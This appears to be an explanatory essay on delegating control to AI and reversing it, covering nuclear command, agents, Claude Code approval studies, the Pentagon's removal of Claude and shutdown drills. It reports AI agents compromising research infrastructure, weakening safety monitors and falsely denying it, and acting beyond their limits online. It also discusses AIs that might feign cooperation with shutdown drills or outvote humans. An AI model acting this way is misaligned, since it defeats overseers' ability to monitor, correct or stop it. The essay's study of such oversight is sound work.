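Governments have set firmer limits on delegating control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision itself.

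The word "informing" makes the first promise much stronger. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that America had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve hundreds, and he refused to report the attack as confirmed. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alarm. Petrov said later that nobody would have objected if he had passed the warning on.

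The Soviet leaders would still have made the decision, but within a few minutes and on the basis of a machine's mistake. A government could keep the Biden–Xi agreement and still have AI do Petrov's job of assessing attack warnings. None of these promises includes a way for other countries to verify compliance.

### Spending money and running companies

Consumers have started to give AI access to their email and money. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Fortune reported that OpenAI opened them on 2 December 2026 to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta has a rival called Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half.

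That is fast adoption, but the number of accounts doesn't measure how much owners let their agents do. Each agent acts for one person, who can disconnect it, and banks limit what it can spend. Still, if 10 million agents could each spend $200 without asking, they would together control $2 billion. They would endanger people other than their owners mainly if many of them made the same mistake or pursued the same unwanted goal at once.

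Investors delegated decisions to machines much earlier. For years, computer programs have placed most of the orders on American stock markets, usually by following fixed rules or fairly narrow statistical models. The programs choose the trades within limits that people set. Since 2011, American regulators have required brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits, and to control those checks themselves. The first firm they punished under this rule was Knight Capital, which lost more than $400 million in 45 minutes. Exchanges also halt trading in the whole market if the main share index falls 7 per cent in a day. Some expensive accidents led to these rules, which already require something close to the third trading firm's automatic cut-off.

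Good evidence about AI managing companies is much scarcer. Most big American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires every director to be a natural person. A board therefore can't give an AI a vote, but its directors could follow an AI's advice every time without anyone outside the board knowing.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of what businesses let general-purpose AI do. Anthropic looked at about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and had Claude rate each kind of action from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Trading cryptocurrency for profit was among the most autonomous, at 7.7, but scored only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or part of a test. Nearly half of all the actions were software engineering, and no other business use made up more than a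 few per cent.

### A cooling plant and a cabinet minister

Google's data centres are a well-documented case of AI operating a physical system. In 2016, AI from DeepMind cut the energy used for cooling, but it only recommended changes, which staff then made. In 2018, Google let it control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the settings that would use the least energy within safety limits. Ordinary control software at the site checked each instruction against the operators' limits before carrying it out. Google said the system cut the energy used for cooling by about 30 per cent on average.

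The AI controlled the machinery without anyone approving each instruction. But it could adjust only the cooling, and the operators could end AI control at any time, which would return the site to its ordinary automatic rules. The grid company had no such fallback after its staff forgot how to balance the grid.

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI program called Diella as a minister and said it would gradually take over decisions about public contracts to keep corruption out of them. However, the decree that set up the government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so Diella had a minister's title without a minister's legal authority. In Kokotajlo's decision handoff, by contrast, a human keeps the title and an AI makes the decisions.

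Much simpler software has had more power over citizens. From 2016 Australia used a program, later known as Robodebt, to compare welfare payments with averaged tax records and demand money back from hundreds of thousands of people, with little human checking. It used simple arithmetic, not AI, and was unlawful. Evidently, a government can let a machine make decisions just because it expects to save money, without believing that the machine is wise.

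Some laws limit which decisions can be left to machines. German officials may leave an administrative decision entirely to a machine only if a law allows it and the decision involves no discretion. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them.

These laws protect the citizens whom decisions affect, but they are less useful inside government, where AI may affect what officials know. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a trial in which AI will help the department manage what it keeps secret. If officials came to accept the AI's judgements without checking them, it would influence what their colleagues could find out.

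### Research inside OpenAI

AI companies probably delegate more to general-purpose AI than anyone else does. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35 per cent of those that involved starting the training, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

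The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had done what researchers asked, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The time a person would need for the tasks was also an estimate. OpenAI revised the method for the November edition, so the two editions' figures aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement might come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers learned to give agents clearer tasks, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* reports that agents' work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort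 to fix.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. Benchmarks had suggested the tasks could be more than 30 times as long. Naam thinks these figures count against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. A manager deciding whether to stop checking an agent would care more about the 80 per cent figure than the 46 per cent one, and might want something closer to 99.

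None of these numbers measures authority, because an agent could complete every task it was given while people chose all the tasks. OpenAI described roughly this arrangement in September, when it said that people still set the research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to release a model. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

The company's researchers gave similar answers about where ideas came from. Those who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited only people. One interviewee had no confidence that people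 would keep this lead for long.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, gives a reason people might want to keep choosing the direction of research. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars. The original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and answered criticism by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written them.

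However, people who choose the direction of research can still lose track of what the agents are doing. In October, OpenAI's researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agents' work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. A researcher who did only checking for eight hours a day could spend about ten minutes on each hour of that work. The agents also do some of the checking, such as watching a training run for problems. OpenAI's agents have taken on some of the same kinds of work as Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, though their position is nothing like Agent-4's.

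### How people supervise coding agents

Claude Code, the coding agent that illustrated Kokotajlo's two handoffs, used to ask permission for each action unless the user changed its settings, so Anthropic has unusually good records of how people behave when they are supposed to supervise an AI.

In Anthropic's February 2026 study, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among people who had used it for 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is probably part of the explanation, but an agent left alone may also go wrong more often, and 17 per cent of interruptions happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

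Later data are less encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the requests they see. That could be sensible, since most requests are harmless. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and partway through replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

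Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automated check, in which a separate AI reviews each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. People caught just six that the check had missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6 per cent. The share of dangerous commands that people caught fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real programmers may be more careful. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions where a person approved the actions and 2.4 per cent of those that used the automated check. This comparison is weaker because users chose which method to use and an AI judged the harm.

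In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual subscribers and small teams. Users can turn it off, and if it blocks three actions in a row, the agent goes back to asking them for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The company has a commercial reason to like the experiment's result, since an agent that doesn't stop to ask gets more done. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that asking a person to approve every action doesn't work, which Narayanan and Kapoor and their opponents all believe.

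People responded by delegating the supervision to AI too. This probably made them safer from ordinary accidents, but it would protect them less from the danger Cotra describes if the agent and its supervisor had picked up the same unwanted goals in training.

The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work. People seem to use their judgement when they get an occasional question about something they care about, but to stop using it when they get dozens of small ones.

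### Soldiers, aircraft and bad advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, which is excessive trust in a machine's advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually got advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

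Participants who knew the least about AI changed their answers after its advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI apparently makes people more willing to defer to it, until they know enough to become warier.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. On the easier images, where a careful person could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for other differences.

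Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as distrust of algorithms. That figure may be too high, because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet agreed with the AI from the start and had no reason to switch. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, and the 236 cadets would have received AI advice in only about 524 easy rounds (four-ninths of five each).

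People can also cause harm by ignoring a system's correct advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. A rule that a human must always decide would not have prevented this.

The cadets' results support the view that training helps officers resist bad advice. But each cadet judged only ten aircraft, whereas Anthropic's testers performed worst after 50 requests. An officer who approves targets all day in a war is in some ways more like the testers. Neither experiment involved a commander who would have to answer for deaths. That responsibility might make people more careful, or more willing to defer to a machine they could blame.

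### Wide use and command

Much of what people have delegated would be of little use to an AI that wanted to seize power. In Anthropic's sample, 73 per cent of the actions appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These percentages could hide a few actions that matter enormously, since opening a breaker in a power station counts the same as correcting a line of code. The sample also covers only Anthropic's customers, and people may check the work later in ways that Anthropic can't see. Still, people don't appear to have given AI control of their most important systems.

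AI systems that control something directly are usually too narrow to use that control for anything else. Neither Google's cooling system, which can run a plant, nor a trading program could plan a coup. General-purpose models might one day be able to, but they mostly write, advise and program. MIRI's essay predicts that the most powerful and flexible systems will run the economy, but there is little evidence of that so far.

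The gradual "erosion of control" that Hendrycks and his colleagues described fits better. Consumers and businesses have clearly begun to hand over emails and paperwork, and AI researchers are well into handing over complex projects. For the later steps there are mainly plans that could change, such as the American targeting manual.

Armed forces and AI laboratories have come closest to delegating control over things that could decide a conflict. In the armed forces, AI influences which targets people attack, but officers control whether the weapons fire. To use those weapons itself, an AI would have to deceive the officers, which would be easier if they had stopped checking its recommendations. In the laboratories, general-purpose agents already work on the computers where companies build the next models. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that some of its agents had compromised its research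 infrastructure. Those agents were already inside the organisation best placed to make a more capable AI, although they had no weapons or factories.

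## Whether delegated control can be taken back

Handing control to an AI would be much less dangerous if people could reliably take it back, not least because an AI that keeps less of what people gave it needs a larger advantage to win a conflict. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control doesn't qualify. The paper therefore measures how much influence people have now separately from how likely they are to keep or recover it. A country whose AI had just blacked out its cities might have little influence at that moment but a good chance of recovering it.

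The grid company could fail to remove its AI for four reasons. It might lack the legal authority, for instance if the regulator forbids changes to the system without approval. It might lack the technical ability, if the AI has started processes on computers that nobody has listed. It might be able to switch the AI off but depend on it too heavily to do so. Or the AI might resist. Overcoming one of these obstacles is weak evidence that the company could overcome the others.

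### Whether people could agree on a shutdown

MIRI's essay accepts that people could physically switch off servers and power grids, but argues that they would never agree to do it in time. In its example, researchers discover that turning off the internet for three days would avert a catastrophe. According to the essay, no authority has the trust of both left and right, let alone of America, Europe, Russia and China. Opponents would organise against the shutdown however many scientists and generals supported it, and it would fail unless everybody took part.

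The essay's historical example is from 1931, when the US government briefly considered cutting off all electric power for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison after his death. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, so President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights instead. The shutdown proposal failed even though it required no foreign cooperation or belief in a disputed threat.

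The example shows how much Americans already depended on electricity, but it is poor evidence about emergencies. A blackout in Edison's honour would have protected nobody, so refusing it was sensible.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a better comparison. Two crashes killed 346 people within five months. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash in March 2019, European regulators followed the next day, and the United States the day after that. These governments answered to no common authority, and the American regulator had at first insisted the plane was safe. The plane stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. So countries can withdraw a valuable technology quickly without a formal agreement, at least when the harm is obvious and substitutes are available.

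MIRI's essay predicts that the evidence about AI will be much less clear. It says people who want a shutdown will hear that today's systems are too weak to threaten anyone, and later that one more step is surely safe.

A RAND exercise supports this worry. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which players took the roles of senior American officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Governments that disagreed about the culprit would presumably find it harder to act together. Many players also thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but that was because it had already spread so widely in the scenario, so their pessimism is not evidence that an AI could spread that far.

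Stopping such an AI might mean disabling large parts of the internet, as a Vox column points out. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three extreme measures: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools. He chose measures that somebody could in principle carry out quickly and alone. A government acting alone wouldn't need the worldwide agreement that MIRI's essay calls unrealistic. But it would damage other countries' networks without their consent, and a nuclear-armed rival might mistake the pulse for the start of a war.

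### The rising cost of going back

MIRI's essay also predicts that removing AI will mean a greater loss with each generation of systems. Suppose that a hospital saves 100 patients a week, then installs AI and saves 200. Removing the AI later would only return the hospital to a standard that everyone had recently accepted, but people would see it as killing 100 patients a week. If the next system raised the number saved to 250, removing AI altogether would mean 150 more deaths a week.

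That calculation assumes that the hospital would go back to having no AI. If it could switch to a rival system that saved 240 lives a week, dropping the best one would lead to only 10 more deaths a week. The harm from removing a particular AI therefore depends on how good the best substitute is, and it needn't grow if the substitutes improve too, though the harm from doing without any AI would still grow.

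Governments have ordered or funded the replacement of an embedded technology before. In July 2020 Britain told its phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027, because it considered the Chinese company a security risk. The government expected this and its earlier restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. In the United States, Congress set aside $1.9 billion in 2020 to help mostly small, rural phone companies replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese firm, ZTE. The approved costs came to almost $5 billion, and Congress didn't provide the remaining $3 billion until December 2024.

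Both governments had the legal authority or could pass a law to get it. The work was slow and expensive because engineers had to replace equipment across whole networks while keeping the phones working. But Ericsson and Nokia sold substitutes, so nobody had to live without mobile phones, and the old equipment had no way to prevent its removal. The case shows that states will sometimes give up a useful technology they have already installed, but a seven-year timetable would be little help against an AI that became dangerous within months.

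### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The Pentagon replaced an AI model much faster in 2026. Anthropic's Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs for the American military. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain and allowed six months to replace Claude. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

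Capital Brief reported that some defence contractors were replacing Claude within days. The Pentagon took longer. Its chief AI officer said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved by 10 September and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

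The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after the order and more than a month after the deadline. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, cites several people who said the military was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's account of Maven, though they may have been describing other systems. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed these tools "are not just plug and play".

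The switch doesn't seem to have done much harm, but the people who say so have an interest in that conclusion. Palantir's technology chief said it hadn't disrupted operations, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI took over much of the work. Michael thought relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

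Nobody seriously contested the Pentagon's right to change suppliers. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, wrote in March that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude", as The Week reported in *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The Pentagon had the authority to stop immediately but needed until October to finish doing so.

The lawsuits were about how much further the government could go. In August Lin ruled that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier but that the wider penalties were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The ruling also blocked Trump's ban on Anthropic in the rest of the government. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* found that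 by April nobody had issued government-wide instructions for carrying out that ban. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's own exclusion of Anthropic, which was based on a different law.

An essay in Dispatches, *AI and Its Discontents*, had predicted that the government would almost certainly have to back down because Claude was too deeply embedded. The Pentagon proved the prediction wrong by removing Claude, one of the world's leading models, during a war. This is good evidence that a determined institution can stop depending on one supplier, but much weaker evidence that the Pentagon could stop depending on AI, because it replaced Claude with other models. The removal also didn't test what happens when an AI resists. Anthropic fought the government in court, but there is no report of Claude doing anything to prevent its removal.

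The appeals court's reasoning could make future AI harder to stop. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make important military operations fail. Lin had found that Anthropic had no hidden access to the models it supplied for national security systems. Still, an army with this worry will want AI that no outsider can switch off, and can get it by running a model entirely on its own computers. This protects the army from its supplier but leaves fewer people who could stop the AI if the army lost control of it.

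### When AIs have votes

Hegseth could order Claude's removal because Claude had no say in the decision. In their RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to consider what happens as AIs gain a say. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a choice by agreeing with each other. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would lose this power by losing any one member. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

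They describe three ways in which AI could erode people's ability to decide together. An organisation could automate people out of decisions, which they call human disenfranchisement. It could make AIs members of the groups that decide, which they call AI enfranchisement. Or AIs could control the agenda by choosing which options people see.

Moon and Boudreaux's "disenfranchisement" is a much smaller loss than the one that concerns Bales. In their sense, a bank that cut its loan committee from ten people to five would have disenfranchised some humans. Bales is concerned with humanity's influence over the shape of civilisation, which the bank's decision would not affect.

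A committee of nine that decides by majority vote shows how the measures work. Any five members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are 126 such coalitions. Suppose AIs replace the human members one at a time and always vote together. The last column of the table shows how often the AIs would get their way if each remaining human voted by tossing a coin.

| AI members | Human members | Possible all-human majorities of five | How often the AIs get their way |
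|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 126 | – |
| 1 | 8 | 56 | 64% |
| 2 | 7 | 21 | 77% |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 89% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 100% |

On a nine-member committee with four AIs, the humans can still outvote the AIs, but only if all five humans agree. With five AIs, the AIs hold the majority. Replacing just one human with an AI removes 70 of the 126 possible five-member majorities made up entirely of humans, even though that AI has no more influence than any human member. The number of all-human majorities could therefore serve as an early warning, since it falls fastest while humans are still comfortably in charge.

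The same votes might decide whether the AIs keep their seats. Four AIs would need one human ally to block their removal, and five wouldn't need any. People would be safer if someone outside the committee could dismiss its members, as shareholders can dismiss a board.

In the model's formal end state, one minimal coalition decides everything. Five AIs that always vote together produce much the same result, as does a human dictator. It is therefore important to track who belongs to the coalitions as well as how many coalitions there are.

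In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take back power from AIs. The AIs would have to choose to give it back, and might not. People might no longer have the skills to take over from them. And removing AIs from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated. While people are still in charge, they can address the last two problems by keeping their skills and limiting how many institutions depend on the same system.

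Control of the agenda is the hardest of the three mechanisms to measure, because the votes don't reveal it. Nine humans could vote freely on three options without knowing that an AI had discarded a fourth. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how wide the AI's authority is. These measures are useful, but a low rate of overrides could mean either that the AI's recommendations are good or that nobody is paying attention. Anthropic had to plant a dangerous command to find out which was true of its coding testers.

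### AIs that overstep

Real cases of AIs exceeding their authority have so far been much smaller than anything in RAND's exercise. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes one from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During a cybersecurity evaluation, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' cybersecurity filters were off, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

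This was a successful but easy test of technical ability. The institute controlled the machines, could stop them without anyone's permission, and didn't rely on the agents for anything. The agents had disobeyed limits on what they could do, but the account contains no sign that they resisted the shutdown. The hour is counted from when the institute noticed the problem, after the agents had already acted.

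OpenAI has disclosed two cases that are closer to resistance. ABC News reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation.

An agent that weakens monitoring just to finish its work can still keep people from learning that they need to intervene. OpenAI discovered these cases, which is mildly reassuring, but a company can't disclose cases it misses. Weakening a monitor also falls far short of defeating an attempt at removal, which neither case tested.

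Stopping an AI is easiest before anyone depends on it. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had competitors to worry about, but it had the authority to cancel the release, and no customers had built their businesses around the model.

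This decision counts against MIRI's prediction that each stronger system will receive power as soon as it appears. But it depended on the tests finding a problem, and they would have passed the kind of model Cotra worries about, which behaves well until it can't be removed. Cancelling a release also doesn't stop a company from using a model in its own research, which is where the danger in *AI 2027* begins.

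### Timing a revocation

The Eurasia Review article proposes that armed forces test revocation before they need it. In its example, an operator suspends an AI's authority to redirect military shipments. The screen confirms the order, but another agent, to which the AI had delegated part of the job, keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. A good test would therefore use records that the AI couldn't alter to check whether the order reached every agent and queued task.

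The test should also measure how long this takes. People keep control only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the AI + time to confirm < time until serious harm

Suppose a fault in the grid company's AI will wreck a transformer in ten minutes. The staff need four minutes to notice it, five to get a manager's permission and three to cut off the AI. They finish two minutes too late even though everyone did their job. If the company lets them act without permission, they have three minutes left to check that the AI has stopped. The UK institute's response time of under an hour was good for a laboratory, but it would have been too slow to save Knight Capital, which suffered its losses in about 45 minutes.

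These numbers should describe the slowest responses as well as the average, since one long delay may be enough to cause a disaster. Organisations would need to repeat the test whenever they installed a new model or gave a model new permissions. The article also argues that when records are missing, an organisation should have to show that it still has control, and should reduce the AI's permissions if it can't. The committee in *AI 2027* did the opposite when it kept using Agent-4 because the evidence against the AI was inconclusive.

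### Running for 72 hours without AI

A fast shutdown isn't much use if the institution then stops working. One test of dependence would be whether a hospital, chemical plant or ministry could run for 72 hours without AI, this week and under stress. Moon and Boudreaux similarly recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and that governments consider a minimum number of humans in the groups that make high-stakes decisions.

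A chemical plant could decide in advance what would trigger a return to manual control, such as failing sensors or suspected hacking, and who on each shift could order it. It could then time how long staff took to make the plant stable, with a target of 30 minutes, and might discover that newer staff had never run the equipment without AI. Chemical plants already have separate safety systems that shut equipment down at dangerous temperatures or pressures, whatever the AI is doing. These systems can prevent an explosion but can't keep the plant producing for three days. After a failure, the AI could return as an adviser at first, while staff compared its recommendations with their own decisions.

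In December 2015, hackers opened the breakers at three electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored power within about six hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. Institutions can also recover manual skills they have dropped. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Luckily, some people still knew how to teach the subject.

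Shutdown drills do more harm as AI becomes more useful. If the AI in MIRI's hospital saves an extra 100 patients a week, turning it off for 72 hours would lead to about 43 more deaths. No hospital should do that for practice. The hospital could instead use simulated patients, or have doctors make decisions first while the AI checked for mistakes, but neither would fully prove that it could manage without the AI.

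Companies also have a reason to skip drills, because a rival that employed no spare engineers could charge less. A government could remove that advantage by making the drills compulsory, as with drug tests.

Drills are least useful for testing whether an AI would resist a real shutdown. An AI that intended to resist would have good reason to cooperate with a drill, so even a hundred successful drills might show only that it knew they were drills. People can reduce this problem by using shutdown methods that don't need the AI's cooperation, such as cutting its power at a switch it can't operate. The grid company would still need staff who could balance the grid by hand.
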